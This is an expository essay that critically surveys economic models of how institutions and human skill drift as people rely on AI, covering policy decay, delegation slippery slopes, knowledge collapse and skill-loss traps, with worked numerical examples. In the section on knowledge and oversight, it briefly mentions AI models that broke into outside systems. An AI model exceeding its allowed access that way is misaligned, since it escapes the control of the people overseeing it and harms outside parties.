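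The proposer can demand a policy concession in return for repairing the law. Suppose the proposer wants a policy of 1, the opposition wants 0, and the policy is now 0.5, with losses again equal to squared distance. Decay then adds 0.24 to each side's loss. If the opposition rejects the repair, it loses 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. It will therefore accept a repaired law with the policy at 0.7, since 0.7² is also 0.49. If the same amount of decay occurs three more times, and the proposer bargains the same way over each repair, the policy moves to 0.85, then 0.98, then 1.

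The opposition never does worse by accepting a repair than by refusing it, yet four repairs move the policy all the way to the proposer's ideal. If there had been nothing to repair, the opposition would have rejected a single move from 0.5 to 1. This isn't strictly institutional drift, because the formal rules change each time. But it may describe much of what happens to institutions as AI makes their rules obsolete, since whoever drafts a necessary update can add changes that aren't needed.

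In the model so far, the opposition cannot gain power. Callander and Martin next assume that voters blame the governing party for unrepaired decay, so the opposition can win power by blocking repairs. They cite the bipartisan border security bill of 2024, which Republicans in the US Senate blocked although it contained much that their party had long wanted. Donald Trump had argued that passing it would help Joe Biden in the coming election.

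The threat of obstruction changes who benefits. Callander and Martin prove that, if the parties are patient enough, the proposer must make concessions when decay is small but benefits when it is large. In their numerical example, decay averages 1 per period and the discount factor (the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period) is 0.9. A proposer that already has its ideal policy must then make concessions more than 94% of the time. Occasionally, large decay lets it move the policy most of the way back.

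The policy never settles, although both parties play a Markov perfect equilibrium throughout. An analyst can still forecast how often the policy will be in each position. Callander and Martin simulated a thousand histories of a thousand periods each and found that the policy spent much of its time near the middle.

They also found that the opposition blocks repairs when the existing policy is already close to what it wants, because the proposer then has little to offer it. If this carries over to AI, a party out of power that mostly likes the existing rules has the strongest reason to let them go out of date. Faster change would hurt both sides. In the simulations, raising average decay from 0.5 to 1.5 per period increases each party's average loss from about 0.26 to 0.33, compared with 0.25 if they could hold an efficient policy at the midpoint forever.

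Decay, like the earlier shift, is exogenous. Nothing the parties do affects its pace, so neither model contains a quasi-parameter. This simplification is reasonable for a housing law that becomes outdated as rents rise, but it works poorly for AI laws because they affect how quickly companies develop and adopt the technology that makes the laws obsolete.

### The slippery slope

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study a different kind of change, in which today's choice determines who will choose tomorrow. In one of their examples, the elite under an absolute ruler would prefer a constitutional monarchy, perhaps because it is better for business. But the new constitution would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite may keep absolute rule.

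The housing office could face the same problem. Suppose the caseworkers can decide whether to let the AI system make recommendations, and they value three regimes as follows.

| Regime | Worth to the caseworkers per period | Who decides on the next regime |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide every claim unaided | 5 | Caseworkers |
| The AI system recommends and caseworkers decide | 8 | The city's technology department |
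| The AI system decides | 1 | The city's technology department |

The technology department wants the AI system to decide. Once it controls the budget and the data, it takes the office there after one period, and there is no way back. If *δ* is the caseworkers' discount factor, staying where they are is worth

5 + 5*δ* + 5*δ*² + … = 5/(1 − *δ*)

and accepting recommendations is worth

8 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 8 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

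Accepting is better only if 8 − 7*δ* is more than 5, which requires a discount factor below 3/7, or about 0.43. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 50 and accepting only 17, so the caseworkers refuse. They would prefer the recommendations, worth 80, if they could be sure that the change would stop there.

Giving the caseworkers a binding veto over full automation would let them accept the recommendations safely. Strong protection against the last step can therefore make the first one more likely, much as the supermajority rule makes the council willing to delegate. Demonstrating how good the recommendations are would work less well, because the caseworkers have not objected to their quality, though an outsider might see their refusal as a foolish dislike of technology.

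The caseworkers' choice also depends on how long the middle regime lasts. If it lasts *T* periods instead of one, they accept when *δ^T* is below 3/7. At a discount factor of 0.9, nine periods are enough. People who would refuse a quick slide may accept a slow one because they expect more good years first.

Job tenure has the same effect. Suppose a manager with the same payoffs discounts each year by 10% and has a one-in-three chance of leaving her post each year. If she cares only about her time in the post, her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and she accepts if the middle regime lasts just two years. A succession of such managers will make impatient decisions for their office even if none of them is personally impatient.

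Near the threshold, small differences in an office's discount factor lead to very different outcomes. At 0.42, the office is fully automated after two steps, whereas at 0.44 it stays where it is permanently. Acemoglu has since argued that periods of disruption can amplify the effects of small existing differences on institutions, and has suggested a parallel between the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century and decisions about AI today.

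In neither office, however, is the change gradual. One moves as fast as the rules allow and the other doesn't move at all.

### Steps too small to refuse

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume a fixed, finite list of regimes. *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations* (Gieczewski 2020) shows that their result that patient people can stop at the top of the slope depends on this assumption. In its example, a town's residents vote on a local tax. At a rate of 20%, the median resident wants 18%. But a rate of 18% would attract a population whose median wants 16%, a rate of 16% would attract one whose median wants 15%, and so on down to 10%. Residents who care only about the next period cut the rate quickly. One might expect residents who look further ahead to refuse the first cut, as the caseworkers refused the recommendations.

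They don't refuse if the cuts can be as small as they like. If the median resident cuts the rate by a tiny amount, she gains roughly in proportion to the cut. She gives up control to a new median resident, who wants almost what she wants and so will choose almost what she would have chosen. As the cut gets smaller, the loss from giving up control shrinks faster than the gain, so a small enough cut is always worth making. Gieczewski proves that, under fairly general conditions, the town keeps cutting the rate until it reaches one that the median resident at that rate has no immediate wish to change.

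Patience slows the process but doesn't stop it. If losses grow with the square of the distance, and each median resident wants to close a fifth of the remaining gap to 10% (which roughly reproduces Gieczewski's figures), then the gap shrinks each year by a percentage equal to about a third of residents' annual discount rate. With frequent votes, the gap takes about 35 years to halve at a discount rate of 6%, and about 69 at 3%. Residents who voted annually and cared only about the next year would halve it in about three years.

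This is gradual change with perfect foresight. Nobody makes a mistake, behaviour does not change suddenly at any threshold, and in any given year the town has not yet reached its steady state. The process can also be path dependent, because if there are several steady states, the initial tax rate determines which one the town reaches. Although residents choose these cuts, the median resident's gain from the whole series, compared with keeping the current rate forever, falls towards zero as votes become more frequent.

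Gieczewski extends the result to cases where a policy directly determines who holds power. If a state can extend the vote to any share of the population, a series of small extensions may lead to full democracy. But if it can extend the vote only to a few broad groups, such as landowners or men who can read, those in power may refuse the next extension indefinitely.

The same reasoning suggests that when an institution delegates to AI, the size of the steps may matter as much as foresight. Suppose the housing office lets its AI system decide claims worth less than £100 a month and can raise that limit by £5 at a time. Even farsighted caseworkers may agree to each increase. If the rules allowed only recommendations or full automation, they could stop at recommendations. Regulators who want people to be able to stop further delegation might therefore prefer a few widely separated levels of autonomy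 to a limit that managers can adjust continuously.

But this works only if a small increase in the limit shifts control only slightly. If the first £5 brings in the technology department and gives it control over all later increases, the caseworkers face the three regimes in the table again and should refuse. With AI systems, control could plausibly shift gradually or all at once. The number of claims a system handles can rise smoothly even if the contract that determines who may switch it off changes hands in one day.

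### Impatience, mistaken beliefs or no decision

Can the same models describe a slide that nobody foresees? To some extent they can. Suppose the caseworkers believe there is only a probability *q* that recommendations will lead to full automation, and that otherwise the recommendations will stay as they are forever. They accept if

*q* × *δ* < 3/7

Impatience and disbelief therefore have the same effect in the inequality. Caseworkers with a discount factor of 0.4 who are certain of the slide behave just like caseworkers with a discount factor of 0.9 who put its chance at 44%. An observer who sees only that they accepted the recommendations can't tell the two groups apart.

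A credible warning would separate the two cases. If the caseworkers learn that almost every similar office automated fully within a year, only the patient ones should change their minds. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who approved actions freely despite knowing of incidents seem to have had a warning already. Treating all unforeseen drift as impatience would be a practical mistake, because it would imply that warning people about it is useless.

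Some people look only a short way ahead. A caseworker who considers just the next period compares 8 with 5 and accepts, whatever her discount factor. It would be odd to call her impatient, since she may be saving diligently for her retirement. Callander and Martin mention that the political scientist Parth Parihar has written a version of the policy decay model in which policymakers have limited foresight. A theorist can therefore build short foresight into a dynamic game, but must specify how far ahead each player sees.

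An institution can also persist with something that isn't working even when beliefs are accurate. *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) studies organisations that people can join or leave while an experiment is under way. Bad results make all members more pessimistic, but they also drive out the cautious ones. If the departures have the larger effect, the organisation may continue the experiment forever, even as evidence against it mounts.

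For example, nine caseworkers might vote on whether to continue a trial of a new AI system. Five would stop if they put its chance of working below 50%, and the other four only if they put it below 20%. Bad results lower everybody's estimate from 60% to 40%. If all nine are still there, they end the trial by five votes to four. If two of the first five have already found other jobs, the trial continues by four votes to three. Correcting beliefs wouldn't help, because nobody misread the evidence, so someone would have to ask the two who left.

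A person who has never thought of full automation is harder to represent. She acts as though *q* were zero when she chooses, so the inequality predicts her decision correctly. But under Bayes' rule, no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. People do notice possibilities they had never considered, and then they often change what they want as well as what they expect. The three-regime model can't represent this change, because its list of regimes is complete from the start.

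It isn't clear that anybody in the housing office made the choice. A caseworker who read the recommendation before the file was deciding how to spend ten minutes, and neither she nor anyone else was comparing one regime with another. We could still fit a discount factor and a value of *q* to the office's path over five years, but they would describe a planner who doesn't exist, so warning the planner or giving the planner a longer contract would have no effect.

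The skill equation for Ana and Ben suits this case better, because their skill changes as a by-product that neither is trying to control, whereas the councillors chose their long-run path.

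## Knowledge collapse: an equilibrium model in which AI advice erodes shared knowledge

A caseworker who works through a difficult claim learns what to do for that applicant. She may also learn something about how claims go wrong, which the whole office can use if she tells her colleagues. She makes the effort to resolve the claim, and the shared lesson is a by-product. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an equilibrium model of such by-products, in which AI advice on individual cases can erode a community's shared knowledge even though everyone responds optimally at every step.

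Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) used the phrase "knowledge collapse" before Acemoglu and colleagues did, for a narrowing of what the public knows because language models tend to give answers near the centre of their training data. Acemoglu and colleagues use it to mean that shared knowledge falls to zero because people stop adding to it.

### Learning for oneself and for others

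Each period has a new cohort of people. Each person makes two guesses, one about a general fact that is the same for everybody (such as how a disease works) and one about her own case (such as what is wrong with a particular patient). A guess succeeds if it is within one unit of the truth.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. With precision *X*, a guess succeeds with probability

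*G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance and a precision of 4 gives 95%. Let *X* be the stock of shared general knowledge, which each cohort inherits free of charge. A person's precision about her own case is

*Y* = *v* + *λe* + *τ*

Here *v* is what she would know anyway, *e* is her learning effort, *λ* is how much a unit of effort teaches her, and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Her expected payoff, leaving out a constant, is

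*U* = *bG*(*X*) + *kG*(*X*)*G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge by itself, the second is the extra value of getting both guesses right, and the third is the cost of effort. Knowledge of the case is worth nothing without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who has noted every symptom may still be unable to help if she doesn't understand the disease.

She increases her effort until another unit costs as much as it brings in:

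*kG*(*X*) × *λg*(*Y*) = *e*^(α−1)

where *g* is the slope of *G*. More shared knowledge raises the left side, so it makes effort more worthwhile. Better AI advice lowers the left side, because someone who already knows a lot about her case gains little by studying it further.

The stock then changes according to

1/*X* (next period) = 1/(*X* + *me*) + *w*

The cohort's effort adds *me* to the stock, and *m* is larger in a community that pools more people's findings. The last term, *w*, represents how much the general facts change between periods, as new diseases or financial products appear. Knowledge declines in this model because these changes make it outdated, not because people forget it.

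The effort condition leaves out a person's contribution to the stock of shared knowledge, because that contribution is too small to make a difference and would benefit only later cohorts. Economists call this kind of uncounted effect on others an externality, in this case a learning externality. It exists before any AI arrives, so people already learn less than would be best for everyone.

### Ten cohorts with an AI adviser

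The illustrative path below follows the model's equations but uses invented numbers: *b* = 0, *k* = 1, *v* = 0.5, *λ* = 5, *α* = 1.1, *m* = 10 and *w* = 0.5. Without AI, the community settles at a stock of 1.03. An AI system with an accuracy of 0.5 then becomes available, and its accuracy stays constant.

| Cohort | Shared knowledge, *X* | Effort, *e* | Chance of getting the general fact right | Chance of getting the case right | Payoff |
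|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.03 | 0.108 | 69% | 69% | 0.398 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.033 | 69% | 72% | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.023 | 63% | 71% | 0.433 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.016 | 59% | 70% | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.011 | 56% | 70% | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.008 | 53% | 69% | 0.362 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.001 | 41% | 68% | 0.279 |

The first cohort cuts its effort by about 70% but still makes better decisions about individual cases, so it is better off. However, it adds only 0.33 to the stock, compared with 1.08 from earlier cohorts, which brings the stock to 1.36. The next cohort's stock is therefore 1 ÷ (1/1.36 + 0.5), or 0.81. With less general knowledge, studying one's own case is less useful, so the second cohort makes even less effort. From the fourth cohort on, people are worse off than they were before AI, and the stock keeps falling towards zero.

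If everybody had used the AI but kept up the old effort of 0.108, the stock would have stayed at 1.03, and every cohort would have had a payoff of 0.462, compared with 0.398 without AI. Each person in the first cohort gains only 0.012 by cutting effort. In this example, the harm comes from people learning less because of the advice, not from the advice itself.

### How accuracy changes the outcome

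The long-run outcome depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, an elasticity that equals 1/(*α* − 1) in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if this elasticity is below 4, the community returns to the same steady state from any positive stock of shared knowledge, so there is no trap. Better AI still lowers that steady state, and as its accuracy grows without limit, both shared knowledge and the payoff approach zero.

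If the elasticity is above 4, as it is in the illustration, where it is 10, zero becomes a stable steady state. When the AI isn't too accurate, there is also a stable steady state with high knowledge. Between them lies an unstable one, which marks the boundary between the two basins of attraction. With the same invented numbers as before:

| AI accuracy, *τ* | High steady state | Boundary | Payoff in the high state |
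|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.398 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.402 |
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.401 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.388 |
| 0.4 | None | None | None |

As the AI's accuracy rises, the high steady state falls and the collapse basin grows, until the steady state meets the basin's edge at an accuracy of about 0.36 and a knowledge stock of about 0.49. Above that accuracy, knowledge collapses from any starting point. The long-run payoff drops from about 0.34 to 0 at this threshold, so a tiny improvement in the AI can cause the whole loss, although the loss would take many periods to appear.

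The payoff in the high state peaks when the AI's accuracy is a little over 0.1. Up to that point, greater accuracy helps because people gain more from better decisions than later cohorts lose in shared knowledge, but beyond it the loss is larger. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff has a single peak under a mild condition on how much people know about their own cases without help. The peak can be at zero, in which case any AI advice is harmful in the long run.

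Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that popular summaries presented these results as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. The theorems are conditional and concern shared knowledge, not what an individual can think.

### Drift that people can foresee

Each person in the model chooses the effort that is best for her, given the shared knowledge she inherits and the advice she can get, but nobody chooses the level of shared knowledge. Every row of the first table is therefore a strategic equilibrium, though only the row before AI is a steady state. The arrival of the AI is an outside event, as Hall and Taylor's objection would require, but it explains only the immediate drop in effort from 0.108 to 0.033. The further fall to 0.001 arises within the model, while the AI and the rules stay the same.

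Nobody chooses this drift, and it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake or being inattentive. In Greif and Laitin's repeated game, cooperation that undermines itself lasts only as long as the players don't see the decline coming. Gieczewski's residents foresee the whole series of tax cuts but vote for each one. Here, people could study the table and still make the same effort, because one person's learning can't save the stock of shared knowledge. A warning about the decline would therefore not change their effort, although it would make patient caseworkers refuse the AI system's recommendations.

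The result depends on each person contributing too little to shared knowledge to consider their effect on it. A hospital that employs a third of a region's specialists would notice if they stopped learning from one another, and a professional body might care about knowledge in twenty years' time. Either would have a reason to consider some of the shared knowledge that people produce as a by-product of their own learning.

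### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can "garble" AI advice by adding random noise, which lowers its effective accuracy. In their analysis, the best policy is a temporary moratorium on the advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy at the level where the long-run payoff peaks.

The moratorium rebuilds the stock of knowledge, and the cap then keeps it from collapsing. In the illustration, a cap of 0.1 is close to the best level, and it is enough by itself if the stock is still above 0.10. If the stock has fallen to 0.08, the cap alone fails because the community is already in the collapse basin. Without AI, however, the boundary is 0.06, so a moratorium lets the stock grow to about 0.107 after four periods, when the regulator can switch to the cap. If the stock has fallen below 0.06, neither phase works. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to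 the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from the MIT research centre that published the paper, calls a two-phase policy necessary, but according to the paper itself, a community with enough knowledge can skip the moratorium.

The calculation scores a policy by its average payoff over an infinite future, so the people who live through the moratorium get no weight. At a stock of 0.08, the first cohort under the moratorium gets 0.116, compared with 0.152 with the AI. A moratorium of four periods would score the same as one of four hundred if both ended in the same steady state, but a real government could not ignore the difference.

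Kallel and El Louadi think the cap is politically unrealistic. No company wants to make its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little interest in an international limit. Accuracy is also hard to define and harder to verify across borders. They see more hope in rules for particular professions, which already restrict how people give some kinds of advice.

A cap is also an indirect remedy for the externality. In the illustration, the best cap gives a long-run payoff of 0.402, while a much better AI gives 0.462 if people keep up their old effort. Garbling looks attractive partly because Acemoglu and colleagues compare it only with other ways of garbling. They don't consider paying people to publish what they learn or requiring them to keep training. Ryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, reports a similar view from the economist Thiemo Fetzer, who blames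 institutions that reward predictions people can sell and neglect verification and shared knowledge.

The model unambiguously supports one milder policy, better pooling of what people learn, which raises the payoff and shrinks the collapse basin. But its effect is limited. In very large communities with *α* at 1.1, doubling the number of people who pool their findings raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable by only about 0.14. It may also matter who does the pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing specialised local AI aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

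### Grandmothers and machines

Everyone in the model is alike and learns only to solve their own cases. The literary scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain older people whose main work is passing knowledge on. She draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argued that women past childbearing age shaped human evolution by helping to raise and provide for the young. An older person in this role benefits when her dependants or apprentices do well, so she still has a reason to teach even when AI advises her on her own case.

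These older people add a constant to *X* + *me*, so the stock can no longer reach zero. Suppose they add 0.05 per period in the illustration, less than a twentieth of what the whole community contributed before AI. With the AI's accuracy at 0.5, the stock then settles at about 0.33. Robbins is right that a small group can prevent total collapse. But people's payoff is then about 0.30, well below the 0.398 they had without AI, so preventing the harm would take a much larger group.

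She also assumes that demography alone determines the supply of experienced people. Today's older experts learned their trade before AI advice existed. If young doctors learn less now, there may be just as many sixty-year-old doctors in thirty years, but they may have less to teach. The constant would then shrink after a delay, and the community would look safe in the meantime.

Robbins points out that Acemoglu and colleagues had already studied the same mathematical change in another form. In one of their extensions, AI systems generate some general knowledge without human effort, which is plausible where a computer can check the answer, as in games or formal proofs. Again, the stock of general knowledge cannot reach zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it.

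That last result assumes that the machines' contribution stays fixed while their advice improves, which seems artificial. The progress that makes AI better at advising a doctor may also make it better at medical research. Kallel and El Louadi therefore let the contribution grow with accuracy, and show that shared knowledge can then rise as AI improves. Their example is AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. They consider the model's weakest assumption to be that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false for mathematics and parts of biology.

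Another extension lets AI improve the pooling of human findings as it becomes more accurate. Shared knowledge still vanishes in the limit unless pooling improves fast enough. With *α* at 1.1, pooling would have to improve by a factor of nearly 150 for each additional unit of accuracy, because effort falls so steeply in this model that few findings are left to pool.

People can also learn about their own cases without learning much that is general. Acemoglu and colleagues represent this by changing the public contribution from *e* to *e*^β. The trap then exists if the elasticity is above 4/*β*. For example, if halving one's effort removes three-quarters of what others learn from it, *β* is 2 and an elasticity above 2 is enough. This may be true of research or diagnosis, where the last hours of work on a hard problem produce most of what is worth telling others.

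### Evidence on effort

Nobody had measured the elasticity when the paper appeared, and Kallel and El Louadi call it the pivotal unknown. A value above 4 means that when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%, people cut their effort by more than 4%. That is a much stronger response than most estimates of how working hours respond to pay, which are below 1, although studying may be easier to give up than paid work. Kallel and El Louadi expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to keep learning because of licensing, legal liability and reputation. The Stone Center likewise says that mandatory training makes learning "sticky", so AI would erode shared knowledge in those professions without eliminating it.

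The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. The number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi warn that programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats. In the model, that would still be a loss, because other programmers learn nothing from a private chat unless a developer trains a later AI system on it and passes the lesson on.

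A stronger challenge would be evidence that people spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find. Studies of AI in the workplace show that people work faster and get better results, but they don't measure what workers add to common knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing the public contributions of teams that received AI assistants at different times, separating people who contribute less from people who stop altogether. Such a study would capture only the short-run response, while collapse depends on what happens after professional norms have had years to adjust.

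They also treat a decline in the quality of AI advice as the theory's most distinctive prediction, reasoning that AI draws on the same shared knowledge. But in the equations, the AI's accuracy, *τ*, stays constant, while people's ability to use the advice declines. Finding that AI recommendations remain excellent would therefore not refute the model. A closer test would be whether people who receive equally accurate advice make worse decisions in fields where public knowledge has become outdated.

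*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a separate model in which people choose between making an effort and using a generative model whose benefit declines with use. They, too, can end up worse off than before AI. This suggests the danger doesn't depend on the particular equations Acemoglu and colleagues chose, but the two models assume similar incentives, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about what people do.

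### Knowledge, oversight and influence

Shared knowledge resembles an oversight norm in some ways. Suppose *X* is what the housing office collectively knows about how claims and the AI system go wrong. Checking a file is worthwhile only if the caseworker knows what a mistake looks like, and each mistake she finds helps her colleagues recognise the next one. If she relies on the recommendation instead, the office knows less and less about how mistakes arise, especially when benefit rules change.

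But a norm also depends on what people currently expect of one another, as Ana and Ben's checking does. In the knowledge model, a person's effort depends on the stock of knowledge, not on what her colleagues are doing this year, so there is only one equilibrium path from any starting stock. An office can stop checking in a week while its staff still know how to do it. It can also resume checking in a week, as the AI companies did after their models broke into outside systems. A stock of knowledge takes longer to lose and much longer to rebuild.

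People in the model also have no reason to oversee the AI. Its advice contains random errors but no systematic bias, and everyone knows exactly how accurate it is. A model of oversight would have to let accuracy fall when people stop checking the advice, or let people misjudge how accurate it is. Acemoglu and colleagues explain why people stop learning about their cases, which is only part of why they stop catching an AI's mistakes.

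The model fits political influence less well. One person can gain knowledge without anyone else losing it, but influence depends partly on who prevails when interests conflict. Once AI holds three seats on the appeals panel, people can no longer decide appeals by themselves, however well informed they are. The knowledge model contains no such conflict. Nobody in it profits from the collapse, and later cohorts would restore the stock of knowledge if they could act together. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect those who profit from replacing people to resist any correction. The model does fit a narrower part of their argument. For example, citizens who no longer understand how housing benefit works may keep their votes but be unable to use them to fix it.

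## AI reliance and human skill: a trap without strategic choice

In the knowledge-collapse model, people weigh effort against what it brings them. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop that assumption. Their learner does not plan or maximise anything. She relies on AI more when its work turns out better than her own, and her skill grows with practice and fades without it. These rules are enough to create a trap, where two people start out almost alike but one becomes fully skilled and the other loses all her skill.

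### Two rates of change

Let *s* be the learner's skill, *p* the share of her tasks that she delegates and *a* the skill of the AI system, all between 0 and 1. The expected loss on a task, which measures how bad the result is, equals (1 − *s*)² if she does it and (1 − *a*)² if the AI does. The model is

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

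In the first equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) represents learning. She learns only from tasks she does herself, and she learns more when she is further from perfect skill. The term Δ*ps* represents forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates and the skill she already has. The constant Δ sets how fast disuse erodes skill. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) slows all change when skill is very low or very high. A beginner, for example, learns slowly because she has little to build on.

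In the second equation, delegation rises while the AI's loss is smaller than hers and falls while it is larger. The constant κ sets how quickly she adjusts, and *p*(1 − *p*) slows the adjustment when she delegates almost nothing or almost everything. Neither equation includes a term for the future or for another person.

In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, *a* is 0.5, κ is 3 and Δ is 2. Two end states attract the learner: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. Another resting point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. Delegation doesn't change there because her skill equals the AI's, and her skill doesn't change because learning (2/3 × 0.5) cancels forgetting (2 × 1/3 × 0.5).

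This point is a saddle, like a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest at the pass, but the slightest push sideways sends it into one of the valleys. The starting points on the ridge form the boundary between the two basins of attraction. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary lies at a delegation of about 0.24. A learner who starts at that skill with 20% of her tasks delegated ends up fully skilled, while one who starts with 30% delegated ends up with no skill.

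Suppose instead that she always delegates 30% of her tasks, whatever the results. Only the first equation matters then, and learning balances forgetting when 0.7(1 − *s*) = 0.6*s*, at a skill of about 0.54. Her skill settles there from any starting level between 0 and 1. Disuse alone therefore lowers skill, but the outcome becomes path dependent only when reliance responds to results.

### Early gains, later losses

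The table shows a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4. In the columns for adaptive delegation, she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks and adjusts that share according to the second equation.

| Time | Skill without AI | Skill, delegation fixed at 30% | Skill, adaptive delegation | Share delegated, adaptive | Loss without AI | Loss, adaptive delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
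| 1 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.25 |

AI helps her at first, but by time 0.26 she would have done just as well had she never used it, and after that she would have done better. She can't tell this from her own record, because she can't observe how she would have done without AI. Her skill and her results both improve until about time 2, and even at time 10, when she can do very little herself, her loss is lower than when she started.

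Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually does worse than if she had practised without it. The gap closes in the long run in the high-skill basin, but not in the low-skill one. The size of the loss depends partly on the model's generous assumption that everyone who practises without AI approaches perfection. Many real caseworkers would level off well before that, and some might never become as good as the AI.

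Better AI enlarges the low-skill basin. If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the boundary at a skill of 0.4 drops from about 24% delegation to just over 10%, so the learner who delegates 20% now loses her skill too. The early gains also last longer, because someone practising alone from a skill of 0.4 needs about 0.7 units of time to reach 0.5 but about 11 to reach 0.9.

However, better AI also makes the trap less harmful as long as the AI keeps working. The dependent learner's loss settles at (1 − *a*)², which is 0.25 when the AI's skill *a* is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.9. The remaining harm is that she can't manage without the AI or tell when it is wrong. This matters a great deal for an oversight norm, but the model leaves it out.

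The low-skill state need not mean zero skill either. In one variant, the learner gains some skill by studying the AI's output. If this pulls her towards the AI's level as strongly as disuse pulls her towards zero, she ends up with half the AI's skill.

### Can lost skill come back?

Huang and Vishnoi's learner stays unskilled because she keeps delegating. If she lost access to the AI at time 10, when her skill is 0.11, practice would bring it back to 0.4 in about 2.2 units of time. After 100 units of dependence, recovery would take about 5.5 units. The trap comes from the feedback between skill and reliance, and losing access to the AI would end it.

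Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim. They conclude that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover, and that this irreversibility follows from their equations without being assumed. They named their model after a result in ecology, in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predators. In their model, better AI takes the place of the richer food supply. Their equations resemble Huang and Vishnoi's, with two additions. People delegate more when others around them do, and someone with no skill can still relearn slowly, at a rate set by a constant, ε, of 0.01.

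The permanence of skill loss is closer to an assumption than a result. Learning in the model is proportional to the sum of existing skill and ε, so if ε is zero, a society with no skill can never regain any. If ε is 0.01, recovery is possible and not very slow. At the baseline learning rate of 0.05, going from no skill to half of full skill takes about 92 time units once delegation stops, because learning speeds up as skill returns. That is well within the 200 units that each simulation runs. The supplement gives a recovery time of about 2,000 units, but even if learning never sped up, recovery would take only 1,000.

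Park and colleagues also report that skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert, though they call this threshold a hypothesis. In simulations of 100 people, average skill ended above 0.8 when AI capability was below 0.8, but at 0.16 when it was 0.9. In the equations, however, the high-skill state remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. They attribute the difference to random variation pushing simulated people across the basin boundary. The starting point may also matter, because the simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8, and delegation is advantageous from the first step if the AI is better than that.

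The most practical result from Park and colleagues is that compulsory practice preserves some skill. With AI capability at 0.9, making people do 20% of their tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40% raised final skill to 0.53.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a whole institution. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect less visible long-term risks. Sahoo argues that AI systems which amplify whatever attracts attention will make this worse. Institutions will react faster, delegate more and lose the staff who could think further ahead. With Sahoo's baseline numbers, an institution's capacity to question AI decisions changes each year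 according to

*C* (next year) = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*u*)

Here *D* is the share of decisions the institution delegates, and *u* is 1 if its capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. The equation always multiplies capacity by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can never grow, and any loss is irreversible by assumption. Even an institution that delegates a tenth of its decisions and uses its capacity every year has about 45% left after a century.

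Sahoo states that an institution with enough initial capacity can avoid the collapse, but the equation allows this only if delegation falls to zero. He also puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without deriving it. He reports that a package of reforms would let capacity recover, but the equation can't produce a recovery. As evidence, he cites a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. A legislature can reverse a fall in spending, so the figures don't show that the loss of capacity is permanent.

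Sahoo calls the outcome a "rational equilibrium", but it is a steady state of equations that don't model anyone's goals or options. Rationality enters only through the accompanying prose.

### Evidence from colonoscopy

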